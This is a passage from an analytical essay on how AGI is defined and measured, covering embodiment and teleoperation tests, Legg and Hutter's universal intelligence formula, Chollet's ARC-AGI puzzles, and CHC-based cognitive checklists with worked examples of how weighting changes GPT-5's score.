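A supporter of the definitional claim can also reply that if AGI means a system that can do the range of work people do, it should be compared with that whole range, which no individual has to cover. Hawking could not have worked as a roofer, and neither could most physicists, but this takes nothing away from their intelligence. "AGI" in this sense describes a capacity for work more than a quality of mind, and it is possible to have one without the other.

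Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist, would reject the terms of this argument. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, they hold that human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective" and does not operate mainly in isolated individuals. On this view, physical ability would not be enough either, because a robot would still lack a place in a society.

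### The same robot with a person at the controls

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want poor hardware to lower a mind's score. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can test physical ability while respecting that principle. A person first does the task through the robot's cameras and motors, and then the AI system tries it with the same robot. If the person can make the coffee and the AI can't, the AI failed because it controlled the robot poorly, since the arms were good enough for the task. The comparison also avoids the paralysis objection, because the person and the AI use the same body.

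People can do delicate work by controlling a robot remotely. In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg this way. The delay between the surgeon's movement and its appearance on the screen was about 155 milliseconds, and the team had estimated that they could operate safely with a delay of up to about 330.

ALOHA, a robot that Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows a more direct comparison because people and a neural network controlled the same arms. It is a pair of inexpensive arms that a person controls by moving a matching pair. People used it to carry out fine tasks, and the network learned from recordings of them. After about ten minutes of demonstrations, the network slotted a battery into place and opened a small condiment cup in roughly 80–90% of attempts, but it threaded a Velcro cable tie in only 20%. People had repeatedly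 threaded the tie with the same arms, so the controller accounted for most of that gap. However, the recordings don't show how often people failed, and a 2023 network is weak evidence of what the best controllers can do now.

Another way to approach this question is to remove motor control from the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, gave 17 models control of a virtual person in a simulated home. The eight tasks, such as setting a table and doing a jigsaw puzzle, came from early childhood activities. At each step the model received three camera views and a list of each object's name, colour, type and position. It replied with a command such as "pick up the cup", which the simulator carried out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.53 out of 100. The models did fairly well at choosing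 gifts, with a top score of 69.06, but none scored above 12.5 at building with blocks or above 5 at working out what buttons do.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. Weak motors and clumsy fingers can't explain the low scores, because the simulator handled the movement. The models had trouble perceiving, planning or using the commands. To find out how much of that trouble came from the commands, an examiner could give a person the same three camera views and list of objects.

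A teleoperation test is informative only when the human operator succeeds. If the robot's fingers are too crude for the task, the person and the AI will both fail, and the examiner learns nothing about the controller. The operator may also lack a sense of touch. A person plugging in a cable by hand can feel it catch, but many remote-control systems pass back little or no sense of force, so the operator has to judge by eye. Network delay is a further handicap, which software running on the robot itself avoids. The operator's score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the hardware can do, and an AI that equals it may still fall well short of a person using their own hands.

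Practice also complicates the comparison. An operator has decades of experience with objects. Most people would probably operate an excavator badly the first time, and no one would doubt their intelligence because of it. A fair test would have to give both sides a fixed time to learn the robot, much as Hall imagined giving a 10-year-old a week of practice for the coffee test.

A fair result can show that the gap is in the controller, but it leaves open which of the controller's tasks count as intelligence. Those tasks range from deciding which cupboard to open to tightening a grip when a mug starts to slip. Hendrycks and colleagues could no longer blame the AI's failure on actuators alone, but they could still say that adjusting a grip isn't part of the "mind" they want to measure.

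### Positions in between

Several researchers accept a simulated body as a compromise. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluating AGI requires an embodied environment, but theirs exists only in software. Zador and colleagues would let an artificial animal pass their test "whether robotic or in simulation", and leave the transfer to real robots for later. Tan and Jaiswal include virtual environments in their definition of embodiment, but they think only a robot in the real world would be convincing.

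How useful a simulated body is depends on the claim. For the developmental claim it may be enough, if a developing mind needs only to act and see the results. For the diagnostic claim it is a partial substitute for a physical body, because a simulated home can test planning and attention but contains only the difficulties that its programmers put there. It helps least with the definitional claim, because a definition of AGI that includes plumbing requires the system to fix real pipes.

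Another compromise is to test physical reasoning without any movement. Hendrycks and colleagues do a little of this when they ask what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Lassiter and Bent describe two more demanding formats. In visual question answering, the system answers questions about what it sees from a fixed viewpoint. In embodied question answering, it must move around to find the answer. For example, if asked which room contains the blue couch, it must search the house for the couch, deciding where to look and when it has seen enough.

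Questions about physical objects are easy to ask and don't require a robot, but knowledge about objects can exist without skill in handling them, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a system that knows exactly why a bottle breaks may still drop it, and a beaver can build a dam without being able to answer questions about dams.

Another option is to give physical generality its own name. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AGI" for a system that can act effectively across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and can learn what it doesn't know without engineers redesigning it for each task. Being able to do a long list of chores would not be enough to meet this standard. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes a separate scale for robots, modelled on the five levels of autonomous driving. The lowest level covers machines that do isolated tasks, and the highest covers robots that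 understand physical laws and human emotions and behave much as people do. That is much more than most definitions require of non-physical AGI. Separate names let researchers report that a system has reached one kind of generality but not the other. However, "AGI" on its own then refers to the non-physical kind by default. This ranks mental work above physical work, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted people to defend that ranking openly.

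## Can a measure of intelligence avoid choosing tasks?

A measure of intelligence could avoid choosing tasks by counting all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence*, a few years after Legg had suggested the name AGI. They collected experts' definitions and condensed them into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into a formula.

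### A sum over every environment

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person pressing keys. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. Always guessing "one" wins half the time if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

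The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on which computer the program is for. Legg and Hutter use a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and call the one they pick the reference machine.

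The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program length. The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

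The formula doesn't exclude physical tasks. Camera images can be observations and motor commands can be actions, and Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that a computer couldn't simulate the physical universe. The sum therefore includes a kitchen, but gives it a tiny weight. If the kitchen's shortest program is 1,000 bits longer than the coin game's, its weight is 2^1000 times smaller. A realistic office would have the same problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for favouring agents that do well in simple environments.

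The formula also has no human baseline. Legg and Hutter could not say how high a person would score. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses. They could work out that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so the score can only be approximated.

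### How the weights change the ranking

An example with two environments shows how much the weights matter. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at a desk and 0.1 in a kitchen, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the desk has a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2, A's total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 instead, B leads by 0.57 to 0.34, although neither agent has changed. They tie when the desk has five-ninths of the weight.

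Legg and Hutter's formula sets the weights by program length. If the desk's program is two bits shorter than the kitchen's, the desk gets four times the weight, which is the split of 0.8 to 0.2. A different reference machine might have built-in instructions that happen to suit kitchens, making the kitchen's program one bit shorter than the desk's. This three-bit change in relative length gives the kitchen twice the desk's weight and reverses the ranking, with B leading by 0.57 to 0.37.

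Legg and Hutter admitted that agents' relative intelligence can change with the reference machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to any K. This hardly matters for measuring complexity when K is in the millions. But the weights depend on K exponentially, so even a 10-bit translation program could change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

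### How arbitrary the score can be

Hutter later helped to prove that an unrestricted choice of machine can decide almost everything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that it discounts future rewards by factors that have a finite sum. Every environment must have a positive weight, and the weights must add up to at most 1. The paper's set of environments is somewhat larger than the one in the 2007 formula.

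Under these conditions, for any agent that a computer can run, some choice of reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Even an agent that does nothing can be rated almost the most intelligent. The proof puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. All other environments keep a tiny weight, so the weighting still follows the rules.

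The opposite can happen to AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but if the two machines differ, it can score close to 0 while the best agents score close to 1. This time the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first move forfeits all reward and any other first move earns the maximum reward forever.

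*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an examiner can pick one environment and choose a reference machine that makes any agent's universal intelligence score depend almost entirely on it. For example, the score could mostly measure how well an agent performs in a kitchen.

A defender can reply that nobody would use such contrived machines. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) supports this reply by testing agents in environments made from random programs for one simple machine. Minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. However, these were all variants of one machine, so the tests couldn't show how much the results would differ between two very different simple machines.

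Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One researcher tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate each other, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short program to translate to and from a trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the measure would give the kitchen almost no weight, and a person who wants to know whether a robot can cook has little reason to accept that weighting.

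Getting rid of the weights doesn't work either. Without them, one agent could still count as more intelligent than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this condition against any other over all computable environments, because whenever two agents behave differently, each earns more reward than the other in some environment.

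Weighting all problems equally would also fail, even for a finite set of problems. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet concludes from this that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of problems. He argues that for AGI, it should be the range that humans can handle.

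### Learning speed instead of skill

Chollet chooses his range of tasks openly, but he doesn't want to measure how well a system performs them. In his view, developers can produce skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, and the resulting system may excel at that task but be unable to learn anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

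He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. His formula for reaching a sufficient level of skill is

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], summed over the curricula C that lead to sufficient skill

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as sufficient and ω is the value of reaching it. A curriculum C is a sequence of training experiences, and p(C) is its probability. P stands for priors, the share of the solution already built into the system, and E for experience, the relevant new information the system receives in training. GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond what its training and starting knowledge supply. It is 0 if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works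 in the test.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.1 units of experience, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second needs 0.4, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The first system is twice as intelligent on this task by Chollet's formula, although both would score the same on a skill test.

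The formula has the same difficulties as Legg and Hutter's. GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so the formula also needs a fixed reference machine and nobody can calculate it exactly. The value ω also acts as a weight. If an examiner values desk work more than cooking, a fast learner of desk work can outrank a fast learner of cooking, and the opposite values can reverse the result. Chollet accepts this and calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective".

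### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet put this idea into practice with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids (3.3 pairs on average). In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer from scratch and getting every cell right. The original rules allowed three attempts.

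The design controls for each part of the formula. To limit the role of priors, the puzzles rely only on Core Knowledge, the expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that some psychologists think humans are born with. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, so a system gets little experience of it. Since every puzzle is different and some are secret, neither the system nor its developers should be able to prepare for them.

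But an ARC-AGI-1 score is only the percentage of puzzles solved. A system that practised on a million similar puzzles gets the same score as one that practised on none if both solve the same number. Chollet acknowledged that he had no measure of the puzzles' generalisation difficulty and no evidence yet that scores predicted anything outside the test.

For several years the puzzles were hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the secret puzzles was 20% in 2020 and still only about 34% in early 2024, after developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Two human testers had scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000. The 2020 results had also exposed a weakness in the test, because the entries together solved 49% of the puzzles, mostly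 by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and took this as support for Chollet's approach. But its analysis compared cost with performance, while his formula counts information. A system that learned from very few examples would do well under that formula even if it used an enormous amount of computing.

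ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that are harder to solve by trying every possibility. Some combine several rules, and others need a series of steps that each depend on the last. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people could solve. The o3 model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 four teams in the annual competition had passed 85% and the best had reached 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

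Whether 91.25% is above human level depends on the baseline. The winning program did better than a typical tester, since people succeeded in 75% of their attempts on average across the puzzles, but worse than the testers as a group, who solved every puzzle.

High scores are also uncertain evidence of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the next version of the test, argues that some leading models have in effect practised for the earlier versions. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number-to-colour code although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge helped, and it isn't evidence about the December winners. If such practice is widespread, developers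 are once again using training data to produce skill, which the test was supposed to prevent.

### What the puzzles take for granted

The most obvious assumption is that grid puzzles represent learning in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet hoped it would measure more than that, partly because people's results on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at many other things. But he called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the 1970s hope that a chess program would need all the abilities a human player uses. Deep Blue didn't need them, and a program may similarly be able to solve grid puzzles without the abilities that help a person learn a trade.

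Core Knowledge is another choice. It is meant to be fair to people and machines, but psychologists haven't settled exactly what humans are born knowing. The designers also wanted puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", which excludes anything that machines learn easily and people can't do.

Physical interaction is missing as well, though the theory allows it. In Chollet's formula, a task's inputs and outputs could be a robot's sensors and motors. He left out innate reflexes such as a baby's grasp because he considered them too specific to be interesting, unless someone wanted to build an artificial human body. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which would include learning to cook. Yet the ARC-AGI-3 test consists of turn-based games on a grid, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC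 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three versions of the test thus give the kitchen a weight of zero. With that weight, agent A beats agent B by 0.9 to 0.5.

### Is human generality an illusion?

Chollet uses humans as his standard while accepting that they are specialists. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. He still calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense".

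Goldfeder and colleagues, who think people only seem general to themselves, call this a contradiction. They also argue that no system could be good at everything, citing the No Free Lunch theorem and adding that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

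The best objection is that "general" doesn't have to mean "unlimited". The No Free Lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but as Chollet notes, the problems that matter in our universe are a very uneven sample. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that is good at all the tasks people care about. A person who can learn chess, nursing or plumbing has a breadth that Deep Blue lacked, even if they never learn to pack shapes in four dimensions.

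The definition Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead also needs a task list. They count tasks beyond human ability only if the tasks have "utility", which they don't define, though they suggest that economic value or agreement in society might decide it. Their definition is stricter than most about physical work, since "any task humans can do" includes folding laundry. But they say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, so it is unclear whether a single system would have to learn both.

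### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. What a program achieves also depends on its hardware and surroundings, so changing either can change the result even if the program stays the same. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. On this view, the trouble with the reference machine was to be expected, because it stands between the program and the world much as a body does.

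He would assess the software, body and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some that the other can't. An AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance looking for new knowledge against using what it has.

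Comparing the sets of tasks that agents complete avoids having to weight the tasks, but the result can depend on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.5, agent B completes both the desk task and the kitchen task while agent A completes only the desk task, so B is more adaptable. At 0.7, A still completes the desk task and B completes neither, so A is more adaptable. At 0.55, A completes only the desk task and B only the kitchen task, so the comparison can't rank them.

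Bennett also counts how much data and energy a system needs in order to adapt. Legg and Hutter had already objected to including resources in definitions of intelligence. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to consider it more intelligent.

A more serious objection to the artificial scientist is that it makes one profession the standard for general intelligence. Most people aren't scientists, and different sciences require very different abilities. A mathematician can do almost everything at a desk, while a field biologist may have to cross a swamp and catch a frog without hurting it. Bennett's definition doesn't specify which scientist the machine has to match, so it leaves open whether an AGI needs a body that can do physical work.

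## What do the cognitive checklists count, and how far do their scores depend on the list?

Even Chollet's and Bennett's measures need someone to choose the tasks. Other researchers make that choice openly, by listing the mental abilities they think make up general intelligence. Two of the best-known frameworks come largely from Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, worked on both. A third comes from more than 30 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

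### Six levels of performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* rates a system on two scales. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The examples below come from the September 2025 version.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
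| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
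| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Levels 2 and above compare a program only with adults who have the skill being tested, so they are harder to reach than they look. A program that translates Finnish better than 95% of all adults could still be worse than nearly everyone who speaks Finnish.

The performance scale has six steps, but the generality scale has only two. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive tasks (managing one's own thinking) such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The 2025 paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* offers a finer scale of generality, but its top level still covers only cognitive tasks.

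Morris and colleagues give an AI a level as a general system only if it reaches that level on "most" cognitive tasks. They don't specify the tasks or the exact share, but they expect the share to be very high and still below 100%, because people can't do every task well either. They also want testers to keep adding tasks to any future benchmark, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence might be able to do.

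A system can earn a narrow rating on this grid for a physical skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fully self-driving car would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow system. They accept that physical skills make a system more general, but they don't require any for a general rating.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, provides the list that *Levels of AGI* left unspecified. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence.

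Psychologists built CHC theory through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together across many people. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on other memory tests, more than on reasoning tests, the method treats memory as a separate ability. CHC theory has three layers, with the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

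Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10 points each and divide those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. Theory of mind means working out what other people know or believe. In one sample question, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

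A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
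| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
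| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores were very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, a deficit Hendrycks and colleagues call "amnesia". The test checks for this with questions such as what happened in a film the user showed the model last weekend.

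The 57% is approximate because the framework specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and people judge the results by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders could reach different totals. They also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. The sample questions include ones on the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't mean it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability.

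### Ten faculties and no total

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own framework, from March 2026, draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception, or taking in information through the senses
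- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
- attention, or focusing on what matters
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

To evaluate a system, examiners first give it many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be secret so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.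 The ten percentages form a cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns of results rather than adding these percentages together. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. This works much like a minimum rule, because the weakest faculty determines which pattern applies, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor social cognition.

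Some averaging remains, though, because each faculty contains many abilities and the examiner still needs one score per faculty. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest approach is to combine the task results directly and that a statistical model of the system's abilities might be more informative, but they don't choose between the two.

### The physical abilities in the theory

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist. Five of them are physical or depend on senses other than sight and hearing:

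- psychomotor abilities, such as coordination and precise movement
- psychomotor speed, or how quickly someone can move
- kinesthetic abilities, or sensing the body's position and movement
- tactile abilities, or touch
- olfactory abilities, or smell

*A Definition of AGI* includes none of these among its ten abilities, although McGrew co-wrote it. *A minimal dynamical model* counts six omitted physical or sensory abilities without naming them, but only these five clearly fit that description. The other eleven abilities on McGrew's list roughly match the ten in *A Definition of AGI*, which splits long-term memory into two abilities, merges processing speed with reaction time, and leaves out specialist know-how.

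"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, to measure the mind without its hardware. In discussing the framework's limits, it attributes kinesthetic abilities to "alternative frameworks" such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. A reader could easily conclude that CHC theory has no kinesthetic category, but McGrew's list includes one.

CHC theory has no single official list of abilities. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones, while McGrew's version has 16 broad and more than 80 narrow. AI tests based on the theory also differ widely. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five broad domains and scores sensory and motor ability separately, citing evidence that human thought depends on the body. *Structural Ranking of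 the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also scores sensory and motor ability separately, and divides its domains into two groups that each carry half the weight. If one group contained only sensory and motor ability, a system with no body could score at most 50%. Both papers study how closely AI systems resemble human minds, so they have more reason than an AGI test to include the body.

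### Where the body gets back in

Some tasks in *A Definition of AGI* come close to testing physical ability. Under visual processing, an "embodied reasoning" question shows a suitcase and asks which path the zipper should follow to close it. The system has to understand the movement but not make it. A working-memory question asks whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. The "pointer fluency" task, under speed, requires movement only on a screen, where the system uses a mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds.

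The pointer and suitcase tasks hardly affect the total. Pointer fluency is worth 1 point, and the suitcase question shares 2 points with other visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating shapes and reading charts. GPT-5 scored zero on both. Even a perfect score on them would show little about whether a system could close a real suitcase, which may require holding the lid down with one hand while pulling with the other.

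DeepMind's framework goes further, because its faculty of generation includes motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". But it gives motor control a single line, while it lists 13 separate abilities under visual perception. Burnell and colleagues say that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing, but they leave these senses out of the detailed list because their importance for intelligence is unclear.

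The weight of motor control depends on how an examiner scores generation. If text, audio and action count equally, and action divides equally into motor control, computer control and tool use, then motor control is worth one-ninth of the generation score. A system that writes and speaks better than most people could score zero on motor control and still finish above the human median. If the examiner instead took the lowest score within the faculty, the same system would fail. Testing motor control would also be demanding, because the rule that people do the same tasks under the same conditions would require a large sample of people to operate the same robot.

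### How much the list changes GPT-5's score

We can use the published scores to see how GPT-5 would have done with a different list. The figures below are illustrations, not new test results. The last column gives the score of an imaginary system that is perfect on the original ten abilities but has no physical ability.

| List or rule | GPT-5 | Perfect on the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| Published list, equal weights | 57% | 100% |
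| Only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| Original ten, with those three worth 20 points each | 74% | 100% |
| Long-term memory counted as one ability | 61% | 100% |
| Three physical abilities added, each scored zero | 44% | 77% |
| All five omitted CHC abilities added, each scored zero | 38% | 67% |
| Lowest score on the published list | 0% | 100% |

If the list included only the three school-like abilities, GPT-5 would score 29 out of 30, or 97%. Adding three physical abilities, such as coordination, touch and a sense of body position, to the full list would raise the maximum from 100 to 130 points. GPT-5's 57 points would then drop from 57% to 44% of the maximum.

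The zero for physical abilities is an assumption, since Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with a robot. But giving the model 2 points out of 10 for each physical ability would raise its total only to 48%.

Smaller decisions, such as whether to split an ability in two, also affect the score. McGrew's list treats long-term memory as one ability, while *A Definition of AGI* splits it into storage and retrieval and so gives it 20 points. A reasonable reading of the same theory would have the two share 10 points. GPT-5's zero for storage would then count half as much, and the model's total would rise to 61%.

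### Weights, averages and the weakest ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises the use of an average. With an average, a system can make up for a complete failure in one area by doing well elsewhere, but human abilities depend on one another. Someone who can't retain anything will also struggle to learn and to carry out long plans. Fourati therefore replaces the average with a family of formulas:

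AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, from 0 to 1, and p controls how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, the average is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3, the harmonic mean 0.18 and the minimum 0.1.

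Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the current table, but this makes little difference to the result.

The treatment of zeros matters much more. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With the current scores, the same method gives 15%. Raising the floor to 1% gives 39%, although a memory score of 1% is hardly better than zero. GPT-5's geometric mean therefore depends heavily on the floor chosen to keep it above zero, and the final 24% depends partly on that floor too.

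Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things. The best contest entry later solved 91% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, but that doesn't necessarily put it 91% of the way to having all ten abilities.

The main objection is stronger than the replacement formula, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be severely limited. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable.

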